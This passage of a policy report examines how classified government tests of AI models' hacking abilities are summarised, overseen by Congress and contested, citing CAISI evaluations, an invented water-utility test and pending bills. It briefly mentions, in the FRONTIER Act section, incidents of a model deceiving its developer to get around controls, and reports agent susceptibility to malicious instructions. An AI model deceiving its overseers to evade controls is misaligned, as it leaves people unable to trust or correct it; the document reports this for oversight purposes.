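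Other changes removed signs of doubt. In the secret estimate, the agencies introduced their main conclusion with "we judge", but in the public paper they stated it as fact. They also cut their admission that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, but kept their estimate that it held a few hundred tons. The public paper omitted the dissent of the head of Air Force intelligence, who disputed that Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

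The Senate intelligence committee concluded in its July 2004 report that the agencies had misrepresented their judgments to the public by removing the caveats. It also criticized them for leaving out the dissenters' names, and for adding a reference to possible biological attacks on the United States that made the threat sound greater than it did in the secret version. The committee found that the available intelligence had indicated that the tubes were for rockets.

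The committee also found that most of the estimate's major judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. Even a faithful summary would therefore have been wrong about Iraq's weapons, but it would have shown outside experts where the case was weak and which department to ask about the tubes. The White House did not release the main judgments with their dissents until July 2003, four months after the invasion.

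Officials had started work on the public paper months before the estimate and later brought its main judgments into line with it, so the paper was not simply the estimate with its secrets removed. This makes it harder to tell whether any particular omission was deliberate. It also suggests that, in AI testing, the people who wrote the annex, including the dissenters, should compare the finished summary with the annex line by line.

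### Public reports from the Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office has published technical findings on secret programs for decades. By law, its director must report to Congress every year and provide an unclassified version if the report is classified. The director sends the report to Congress and the Defense Secretary at the same time. The Secretary may add comments, but the law does not require the director to wait for approval. Before the Pentagon starts full production of a major weapon, the director must also report whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

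These fixed questions make omissions easier to notice. If the entry on an aircraft covers its range and reliability but not its defenses against hacking, a reader who knows the format can ask why. The NSA could likewise use the same headings in every summary and add a note under any it had to leave blank.

The public reports have become less informative. Starting with the fiscal year 2021 report, the office also produced a restricted version, marked as controlled unclassified information, and moved details about some weapons out of the public one. Members of Congress and their staff could read those details without a clearance but couldn't freely share them with outside engineers. The same kind of restriction kept utility engineers from judging the Aurora test.

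Since Hegseth's cuts to the office in 2025, a short public entry could mean that officials withheld the results, that nobody had time to write them up, or that the office did less testing. The public version should therefore list the planned tests that did not take place.

### Annexes to the two AI memoranda

Presidents also use classified annexes in their instructions on AI. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden issued in October, had an annex on sensitive issues that included countering adversaries' use of AI. The memorandum's public text still described the testing system in detail. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, was to lead voluntary unclassified tests, and the NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. Agencies had to share their results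 with the institute within 30 days of finishing a test, subject to secrecy rules.

The institute also had to report to the President at least once a year on its findings, whether any risks needed fixing, and how adequate the test methods were. The memorandum did not require a public version of this report. But the requirement to report on test methods is unusual and valuable, because it would have made testers write down their methods' weaknesses every year.

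President Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets a 90-day deadline, which fell on September 3, for a classified annex. It describes the annex's contents only as "sensitive national security issues". The memorandum also gives the NSA director and other officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Two White House officials then review the methods before publication, "where appropriate", so the government could publish some of them or none.

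In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen writes that the Biden framework sent testing through a civilian standards body, while Trump's approach brings it in-house. That is broadly right, but the NSA already had a classified testing role under the 2024 memorandum. In the same piece, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the policy as a whole. The larger loss for outsiders is the public description of who tests what and who must receive the results.

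Neither memorandum's public text summarizes its annex, so the faithfulness test doesn't apply. An annex to a presidential memorandum may contain further orders, whereas an annex to a test report contains evidence for a public conclusion. A reader of NSPM-11's public text can't rule out that the annex changes how the NSA tests models.

### CAISI's public evaluations

CAISI's reports on Chinese models show how much a government tester can publish. CAISI released the first major one, on the company DeepSeek, in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

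The press release left out the evaluation's caveats. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". But MeriTalk reported that CAISI had called the results preliminary, warned that its measurements had known limitations, and declined to claim that any model was superior in general.

Its list of key findings has smaller problems. One heading states that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American models, but the evidence below it is that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model. NIST also reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American models tested, but it gives neither rate. The rates could be 1% and 12% or 8% and 96%, and a company deciding whether to use the model would want to know which.

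In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave readers much more information. It published the computing budgets and settings, and it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated from its own tests that it was about eight months behind.

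To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as an exam question with a difficulty *δ*. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. "Eight months behind" comes from the same analysis but makes the gap sound much smaller than "14 times the odds" does. A summary should include the two success rates, 50% and 93%, because most readers can understand them without knowing the scale.

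The hacking score also needs a footnote. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 32% on a set of 285 hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, but it tested DeepSeek's model on only some of them and estimated the full score statistically. Without the footnote, a briefing that cites the 32% makes it look more certain than it is.

CAISI also reports scores on PortBench, a programming test whose tasks it keeps private. CAISI describes what the test measures and how well each model did, which gives companies little to train on. The tasks aren't classified and don't contain attacks on a utility, so the comparison with the NSA's benchmark is imperfect, but it shows that a government tester can publish scores without publishing the tasks.

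The closest precedent for a public summary of an attack test is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The two institutes gave the model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also warned that the simulation was deliberately built with a route for the attack and, like UK AISI's earlier simulations, had no active defenders.

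All of this would help a network manager judge the risk, but the one complete success appears near the end. The key findings at the top state that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the leading models and give the average of 17 steps. A manager who read only those might conclude that the model couldn't finish the attack, so the key findings should also include its one success in ten attempts.

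Publishing exact figures also lets outsiders spot inconsistencies. In the July 8 assessment, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks. In the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, it scored the same model at 24%. The difference doesn't affect the ranking, and a change in the test setup may explain it. But if CAISI had described the model only as "moderately capable" in both reports, outsiders couldn't have known to ask about the difference.

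CAISI could still do this work for American models. According to NIST's page on the renamed center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. Officials could ask it to run a public test alongside the NSA's secret one, even with the reported pause in its publications.

### What Michelle De Mooy would publish

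De Mooy proposes a minimum level of disclosure that wouldn't require publishing test results. Each year the government would release unclassified statistics on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would also send Congress an unclassified summary. If a review led to a restriction, the government would promptly tell the public about the restriction and the grounds for it. In her view, the government should keep specific technical findings secret, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

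She would also limit the possible outcomes to five:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length while testers gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

Each decision would need written reasons. If the review period ran out without a decision, the company could release the model.

The summer of 2026 shows the value of such records. The government's export directive shut down Anthropic's models for nineteen days, and De Mooy can report this only because the shutdown and the return were both public. If officials had privately persuaded a company to hold back an unannounced model for nineteen weeks, nobody else would have known. Under her plan, the delay would at least appear in the annual statistics. The stated grounds would also help readers tell whether a restriction was based on a test score or a competitor's tip.

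Officials would have to design the statistics carefully, because few companies build these models. If the government reviewed three models in a year and restricted one, journalists and foreign spies might quickly work out which it was. Identifying a model already on the market would do little harm, since customers would notice the restriction anyway. If the model is unreleased, officials could reasonably delay the details until the company announces the model, as long as they still count it in the annual total.

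Publishing outcomes could also turn the review into a seal of approval. De Mooy suggests letting companies advertise that a model completed the review, as an incentive to take part. But a customer could take this to mean the model is safe, even though the NSA tested only its hacking ability. Any public statement should therefore specify what the testers examined and which version of the model they had.

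De Mooy also wants the government to publish the categories of ability that trigger a review. The government could add a simple screen based on the amount of computing used to train a model, such as the 10²⁶-operation threshold in an earlier federal rule. She cautions that training compute is a poor measure of risk, because developers can improve a model after its main training run with little extra computing.

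A duty to publish is weak if nothing happens when officials ignore it. De Mooy would require the agencies to notify an inspector general or Congress if they failed to report, and to keep a public log of waivers and extensions. If they repeatedly failed to report, the program would expire unless lawmakers renewed it. An executive order could create the first two duties, but making them last would take a statute, because a later president could cancel an order as easily as Trump canceled the 2024 memorandum.

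### Two summaries of the water utility test

In the invented water utility example, reviewers cut the model's 6 successes in 40 runs to 4. Suppose also that the model started inside the network, that the replica had no staff to respond, and that the testers built no special tools for the equipment. One of the four reviewers dissented. A faithful summary might read:

> An AI model made 40 attempts to take control of the pumps in a laboratory copy of one water utility's control system. Testers counted six successes, but reviewers found that two were scoring errors, leaving four, or 10%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 23%, so we cannot tell whether the model is above the government's threshold. We have low confidence that the result applies to working utilities. The model started inside the network and no staff were there to stop it, which made its task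 easier. But it had no tools designed for this equipment, and an attacker who built some might do better. One of the four reviewers, a control engineer, considers the copy too simple to support any conclusion about real utilities. The classified annex describes the equipment and the attacks.

This reveals no flaw, product or attack method. A reader could infer that the threshold probably lies between 4% and 23%, but that range is too wide to help a company stay just below the threshold.

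An official who wanted to justify holding the model back could instead write:

> Government experts tested an advanced AI model on a replica of a water utility's control system. The model repeatedly took control of the pumps, which at a real utility could leave customers without water. Its success rate was above the government's threshold. Reviewers with security clearances then examined the results.

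Every sentence is true, since the testers' first count put the model above the threshold. But the official left out the correction that removed two successes from that count. The sentence about cleared reviewers suggests that they confirmed the result, but they found errors in it, and one rejected it as irrelevant. "Repeatedly" refers to four successes, and the summary omits the 36 failures. The last sentence is true of any water utility and has nothing to do with this model.

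An official who wanted to release the model could mislead readers in the other direction: "The model failed in 90% of its attempts, even though it started inside the network. Reviewers found that the testers had overstated its success." Those sentences are also true, but they don't mention the missing tools or the possibility that the real rate is above the threshold.

Release reviewers might approve all three texts, because they mainly look for secrets. To catch the misleading ones, the agency could show a draft to a utility engineer without a clearance and ask what the test found and how certain the result is. The analysts who wrote the annex and the dissenting reviewer would then check the engineer's answer. If the engineer thinks the model definitely crossed the threshold, someone needs to rewrite the summary.

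## Reporting to the congressional intelligence committees

Members of the Senate and House intelligence committees can compare an unclassified summary with the classified original if the NSA gives them the original. As elected officials, they don't need security clearances, but their staff do. A utility manager who doubts a public finding about an AI model can ask a senator on the intelligence committee to read the original, but the senator can't tell the manager what is in it.

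### What agencies must tell the committees

The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies involved in intelligence to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures and significant planned activities. Agencies must also provide any information about intelligence activities that either committee requests for its work.

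Agencies may report with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, so they can offer less detail or brief fewer people. But nothing in the Act lets an agency refuse to share information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure.

A president may limit reports of a covert action (a secret operation to influence events abroad) to eight congressional leaders. An AI test in a government laboratory is not a covert action, so officials can't use that rule to withhold reports of the test from the other committee members.

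The Act sets no penalty for failing to report. The committees have to enforce it themselves, mainly through budgets, nominations and public pressure.

### Whether an AI test is an intelligence activity

These duties apply only to "intelligence activities", which the Act only partly defines. It defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations and people. That definition clearly covers what the NSA learns by testing what Chinese hackers could do with a Chinese model, but it may not cover what the agency learns by testing an American company's unreleased model on a replica of an American water plant.

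An agency lawyer could argue that AI testing is part of the NSA's work of protecting government networks, so the duty to report doesn't apply. The committees could answer that the testers probably use intelligence about real attackers and that some of the money may come from the intelligence budget. Congress also set rules for the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2025. The committees seem to have the better argument, but nobody appears to have tested it.

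A pending bill could weaken the committees' position. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 609 would limit the Act's definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Five Republican senators write in the report that they want to keep the agencies out of purely domestic matters, and their examples concern domestic terrorism and disinformation rather than AI. Still, the narrower definition would help an NSA lawyer argue against reporting a test of an American product to the committees. Congress could settle the question by requiring reports on every test under Executive Order 14409, whether or not the test counts as an intelligence activity.

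### Other committees with a claim

| Committees | What they can examine | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Senate and House Intelligence | The NSA's secret findings and its intelligence budget | How utilities and AI companies respond |
| Senate and House Armed Services | The NSA as part of the Defense Department, and contracts with FFRDCs | CAISI's tests |
| House Homeland Security; Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | CISA and its warnings to operators | The benchmark behind a warning |
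| Senate Commerce; House Science | NIST and CAISI | The NSA's results |
| Senate Banking; House Foreign Affairs | Export controls, including the June directive against Anthropic | The technical evidence for a directive |
| Senate and House Appropriations | Spending by all these agencies | Details of individual tests |

Only the appropriations committees fund all four departments with a part in the testing system, and they split the work among subcommittees.

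The members of Congress who write rules for AI companies are mostly not the ones who can see the classified tests. Senators on the Commerce Committee could vote on a licensing system without knowing how often the NSA's current process produces wrong results. The intelligence committees can share classified information with other members, but they control when and how.

Committees can partly fill the gaps with hearings on related subjects. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. The senators' immediate concern is Nvidia chips that may have reached China, but they could also ask him who tested the flaw that led his department to suspend two Anthropic models.

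### How committees get information

A closed briefing is the quickest way for members to learn about a test. But the agency chooses the speaker and the slides, so members have to ask precise questions. In the invented water utility example, a senator who asks whether the model crossed the threshold will hear that it did, with 6 successes in 40 runs. To learn that the test computers recorded 64 runs, the senator will have to ask how many they recorded.

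Committees can request the logs and the written threshold rule, and most agencies negotiate rather than refuse. If talks fail, a committee can issue a subpoena. If an official ignores the subpoena, criminal prosecution depends on the Justice Department, which answers to the President. A federal law lets the Senate ask a court to enforce a subpoena against a private company, but generally not against a federal official acting in an official capacity.

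An AI company's records may therefore be easier to get than the NSA's. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If an auditor's report contained no government secrets, officials would have little basis for classifying it, and a committee could ask the company for a copy.

Congress can withhold part of an agency's budget until the agency delivers a document, which is often more effective than a subpoena. The defense act for fiscal 2026 held back a quarter of Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave lawmakers unedited video of strikes on alleged drug boats. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found that the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill also restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The Congressional Research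 Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for the clearinghouse on AI-related cyber threats that Trump ordered it to build. Appropriators could use similar leverage there by asking how small utilities will use the clearinghouse before approving any money for it.

The intelligence committees can also give orders in secret. Their yearly authorization bill comes with a classified annex containing a schedule of the intelligence agencies' budgets, and the Senate committee says in its report that this schedule has "the legal status of public law". The annex could already limit spending on AI tests or require a report on them, and outsiders wouldn't know. Under the Senate committee's rules, any senator may read the annex.

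A required report is the most dependable of these tools because the agency has to write it even when nobody in Congress is paying attention. The law should specify the report's contents, its deadline and the committees that receive it, and should require an unclassified version. Otherwise the agency may send one classified copy to a committee that has no time to read it.

### Releasing a secret over the President's objection

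The 1976 resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee lets it publish classified information. The committee first votes that disclosure would serve the public interest and notifies the President, who has five days to object personally and in writing. If he objects, the committee can refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and decides whether to disclose the information. The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to publish a secret over a president's objection.

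The House has a similar rule, and its best-known use was partisan. On January 29, 2018, Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee voted to release a classified memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump approved, and the memo came out on February 2. The committee later voted unanimously to release the Democrats' reply, but Trump sent it back for changes, and a redacted version did not come out until February 24. A committee could release a misleading account of an AI test in the same way, so it should publish any minority view on the same day.

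The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. Members rarely disclose classified material this way, partly because their chamber can still punish them and agencies may stop trusting the committee.

### Why a committee may miss a bad finding

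In July 2003 officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the intelligence committee, on a secret NSA surveillance program. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer, he felt unable to evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as a record of his doubts.

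A normal committee briefing on an AI test would be less restrictive, because cleared staff could attend. But few of those staff are likely to have tested an AI agent or run a water plant. A member who suspects that the scoring is wrong can't describe the test to a professor who lacks clearance in enough detail to get useful advice. Congress closed its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, though the Government Accountability Office has since taken over some of that work.

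The committees can recruit their own cleared experts. In the late 1990s the Senate committee had a Technical Advisory Group of outside scientists, who reviewed the NSA's technology and urged the agency to modernize. A similar group today could include a control engineer and someone whose job is reading AI test logs. This would be better than borrowing the NSA's reviewers because the committee would choose the members.

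A committee member who knows that a public statement is false may be unable to correct it. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "not wittingly." Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so publicly. The public learned about the collection three months later from documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

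Committees also depend on agencies to tell them when a problem exists. The Senate committee knew of the secret estimate on Iraq's weapons, so in 2004 it could compare the estimate with the public paper and show that the paper had dropped important caveats. It can't ask to see a dissent in an AI assessment if it doesn't know the assessment exists.

Party loyalty can keep the committee from even discussing secrets it already has. In May 2026 Wyden filed two amendments to the classified annex of the Senate bill. Both were about intelligence activities that worried him. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that they had missed the committee's deadline, and the committee upheld his ruling 9 to 8, with all Republicans in favor and all Democrats and independents opposed. Wyden had submitted the amendments five days before the meeting. He wrote that in more than 25 years he could not recall the committee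 refusing to consider an annex amendment at all. Outsiders can't tell whether the amendments concerned AI.

### The Senate inquiry into CIA detention

The Senate committee's most thorough investigation of a secret program shows that the committee can learn a great deal, but slowly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and brutally interrogated some of them. It briefed a few committee leaders on the methods in 2002 but didn't tell the full committee about the program until September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush announced it publicly.

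In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate. The CIA insisted that committee staff read the records at an agency building in Virginia, on a separate computer network with a section reserved for the staff. Over several years the agency provided more than six million pages, after contractors had read each one to check that the staff were allowed to see it. The CIA put its costs at about $40 million.

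In 2010, early in the dispute over documents, CIA personnel removed about 920 documents or pages from the network after staff had been able to read them. The White House withheld about 9,400 more while it considered whether to claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications from Congress. It never formally made the claim, and the committee never got the documents.

Staff also found an internal CIA review that, according to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, agreed with some of their criticisms. The agency believed the staff were not supposed to have it. In January 2014 the CIA disclosed that it had searched the committee's part of the network, and its acting general counsel asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's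 files, and the agency's director, John Brennan, apologized. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side.

The inquiry also lost its bipartisan support in 2009, when Republicans withdrew after the Attorney General widened a criminal investigation of the interrogations. The wider investigation made CIA officers unlikely to agree to interviews, so Democratic staff continued with documents and transcripts of earlier interviews. Critics complained that the staff had not questioned the people involved, while supporters pointed out that documents written at the time are often more reliable than later explanations.

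The committee approved the report in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6. It then spent two years on the CIA's response and on arguments with the government over what to black out. On December 9, 2014, five years and nine months after the first vote, it released only a 525-page summary of the full report, which runs to more than 6,700 pages. The committee concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress, the White House and the public inaccurate information about how well the interrogations worked. The CIA accepted that it had made mistakes but disputed many of the conclusions.

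Most of the full report is still secret. When Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2015, the new chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the report belonged to Congress, so the public could not obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act.

Committee staff investigating an AI test should get their own copy of the logs, on a computer the NSA doesn't run. They should also interview the testers early, because the logs may not show why someone excluded a failed run. A slow inquiry couldn't help with the release of a single model, but it could still show whether the NSA's tests had been wrong for years.

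Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has more formal limits. The prime minister nominates its nine members, who come from both houses of Parliament, and each house appoints its own. Ministers can withhold some sensitive information, and the committee generally can't examine current operations unless the government agrees. In its inquiry into the treatment of detainees after 2001, it stopped short of final conclusions in 2018 because the government would not let it question the intelligence officers it wanted to hear from. Before publication, the committee sends its reports to the prime minister, who can remove material that would harm the agencies' work. Its report on Russia reached Boris Johnson in October 2019 and came out only in July 2020. The British AI Security Institute belongs to the science department rather than an intelligence agency, so its tests don't clearly fall within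 the committee's remit. The American committees have stronger powers, but the British committee has less open party conflict.

### Senator Budd's letter

Senator Ted Budd, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let CAISI publish its research. But his letter relied on a newspaper report for information about the pause in the center's publications. He may have known more from briefings that he couldn't mention.

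Sen. Budd's office (2026) sent copies of the letter to the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the NSA director, Joshua Rudd. The main officials involved therefore knew that a Republican on the committee wanted more made public. But Budd requested no documents, asked no direct questions and set no deadline, which made the letter easy to ignore. There appears to be no public reply.

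A stronger letter would have requested the instruction itself, the name of the official who gave it, and a list of evaluations that CAISI had finished but not published. It would also have asked whether the NSA had objected to any of them. A single senator can't enforce such a request, but a committee chair with enough votes for a subpoena can.

### The intelligence bills for fiscal 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its annual bill by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, thirteen days before Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The bill's public text therefore doesn't mention the classified benchmark, and the committee's August report doesn't add any duties concerning it. *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, describes the bill as enhancing oversight of the agencies' use of AI. The agencies' tests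 of other people's models are mostly a separate matter, but several sections of the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would help with overseeing them.

| Section | What it would require | Who would get the results |
|---|---|---|
| 701 | A three-year NSA pilot program to share intelligence on foreign threats with AI developers | The intelligence committees, in an unclassified report that may have a classified annex |
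| 703 | A review of the methods and benchmarks that intelligence agencies use to test AI | The section's new text on this review does not require a report to Congress |
| 704 | An NSA test-bed where outside researchers could study AI security | Researchers could publish, except for classified or proprietary information |
| 705 | Reports every 180 days on new uses of AI that agencies are considering | The intelligence committees, in classified form only |
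| 709 | An assessment of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of AI technology | The President and the intelligence committees, unclassified with an optional classified annex |
| 710 | An NSA study of whether the government's process for handling software flaws works for AI | Congress, through reports and a briefing |

Section 704 would help independent checking the most. With the developer's consent, researchers could test a commercial model before its release, in a secure setting and at a subsidized price. The NSA could restrict what they publish only as needed to protect classified information and companies' secrets. The section doesn't give them the NSA's test tasks, but they could write their own and compare their results with any public summary.

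Section 703 would require the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to make sure benchmarks keep up with the models. This addresses the worry that a secret test will become outdated. But that official works for the Director of National Intelligence, so the review would not be independent. Congress should therefore at least ask for the results.

Section 710 is relevant to the encryption findings. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw it has found or keep it secret for spying. The committees could use the study to ask whether the NSA knew of the mathematical weaknesses before AI companies found them.

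The bill would also let an analyst take a complaint to the congressional intelligence committees without security instructions if the Director of National Intelligence gave none within seven days. But Wyden's amendment to restore other whistleblower protections failed by 8 votes to 9.

The Senate committee argues in its report that giving AI companies and researchers faster clearances or one-time access to particular secrets would help the government counter foreign threats. One-time access could also spare an outside reviewer the long wait for a clearance.

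The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own bill in July. The bill would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law and expand its role, give the intelligence community's inspector general law enforcement powers, and forbid agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees. It would also greatly increase spending on advanced AI models for the agencies' own use, which would add to the NSA's interest in getting models early.

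Congress often passes the intelligence bill as part of a larger one. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) contains last year's intelligence bill as Division F. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the next defense bill by mid-October. Neither intelligence bill appears to have become law by early December. If lawmakers attach one to the final defense bill, they could still add a requirement for a report on the classified benchmark.

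### Bills on CAISI and advanced models

On June 25, about two weeks after the reported order to stop publishing, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment until lawmakers could work out what the center needs. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on the number of technical experts it can hire.

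Giving the center a basis in law would make it harder for the White House to rearrange its work. But a law that lists the center's duties without requiring publication would still let officials withhold its reports from the public. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of September 17, 11 AI bills had come out of committee and none had reached the House floor.

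Three larger proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None is law.

| Proposal | Who would check the models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations, with no binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, leads it; Obernolte co-led the first version but is not on this one |
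| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations, with government approval needed before release | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has introduced it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | A discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican |

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, offered auditors the most. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary who would license the verification organizations and receive reports of serious incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Developers would have had 72 hours to report, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, and the GAO would have checked every year whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audit. The text has since been revised, so these duties may have changed.

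Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI draft the strongest of the three. It followed an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By then, the NSA could have tested several generations of models under the present order.

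Evaluators inside the companies could give the government a second set of results to compare with the NSA's. For this to work, the law would have to let them see the NSA's findings and tell Congress when the results differ. It should also require a classified annex for the intelligence committees and a public version for the committees that write AI rules. Without these requirements, a civilian regulator could approve a model that the NSA had privately found dangerous, and the two agencies might never learn why they disagreed.

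### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas. The new chairs will decide which officials to call, which documents to demand and which amendments get a vote. The Senate Intelligence Committee rejected Wyden's annex amendments by 9 to 8. The majority party has a one-seat advantage on the committee, so a similar party-line vote would probably go the other way.

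The Senate confirms the NSA's director and inspector general, so a Democratic Senate could also refuse to confirm nominees who won't promise to give the committee the logs of AI tests. This would put little pressure on the administration if it prefers to leave a post vacant, as the inspector general's was for years.

Bills that haven't become law expire when the old Congress ends in early January. Supporters of the CAISI bill would have to reintroduce it and get it through committee again, despite the unanimous vote in June. The same is true of the larger proposals. In October, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) set out the principles that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wants AI legislation to follow. She may therefore prefer to start with her own bill.

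Trump will still be able to veto legislation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. His officials will control the classified files and can delay handing them over. Democrats also have a political reason to look for models that the administration blocked unfairly, and less reason to look for dangerous models that it cleared. A committee that wants to know whether the tests work should ask for a random sample of both blocked and cleared models.

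## Contesting a classification from outside

A congressional committee can demand an NSA assessment, but a utility manager, university researcher or small AI company has to request it. The best procedure depends mainly on whether the requester already has the document.

| Route | Who may use it | Official time limit | Realistic wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal challenge | Someone already authorized to hold the document | 60 days for a first answer | Months |
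| Declassification review | Anyone who can identify the document | One year | A year or more |
| Appeal to the interagency panel | Anyone whom an agency has refused, or kept waiting too long, on either of the first two routes | None | Years |
| Freedom of Information Act request, then a lawsuit | Anyone | 20 working days for the request, none for the court | Months for an answer, often years for a final ruling |

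### Challenges by people who hold the document

Under Executive Order 13526, people with authorized access who believe in good faith that information is wrongly classified are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its classification. A CISA analyst, a laboratory reviewer or an AI company's cleared employee could challenge an NSA assessment this way. The challenger only has to ask why a paragraph is Secret. An impartial official or panel must review the challenge, and the agency may not retaliate. If the agency hasn't answered after 120 days, the challenger can take the matter to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel.

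In 2012 people filed about 400 formal challenges, and agencies changed the classification in roughly a third of the cases. That is a good success rate, but challenges are rare compared with the tens of millions of classification decisions agencies make each year. Many people probably ask a document's author to fix a marking instead of filing a challenge.

A narrow challenge is the most likely to succeed. In the invented water utility example, a reviewer could challenge the classification of only the sentence giving the result as 4 of 40 runs, not the attack details. Even a successful challenge doesn't automatically allow the reviewer to publish the sentence, because the agency may have another legal reason to withhold it.

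### Declassification review and the interagency panel

Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular document for declassification, but the requester must describe it well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort. That is difficult for AI tests because the NSA doesn't publish the titles of its assessments or the names of the models it tests. A public summary that mentions a classified annex would give the requester a document to name.

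The agency has a year to decide. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency, and then to the interagency panel if the agency denies the appeal or takes more than 180 days to decide it. The procedure doesn't cover intelligence files that Congress has exempted, papers from White House staff who only advise the sitting president, or documents in pending litigation, so someone suing for a document can't use it during the case.

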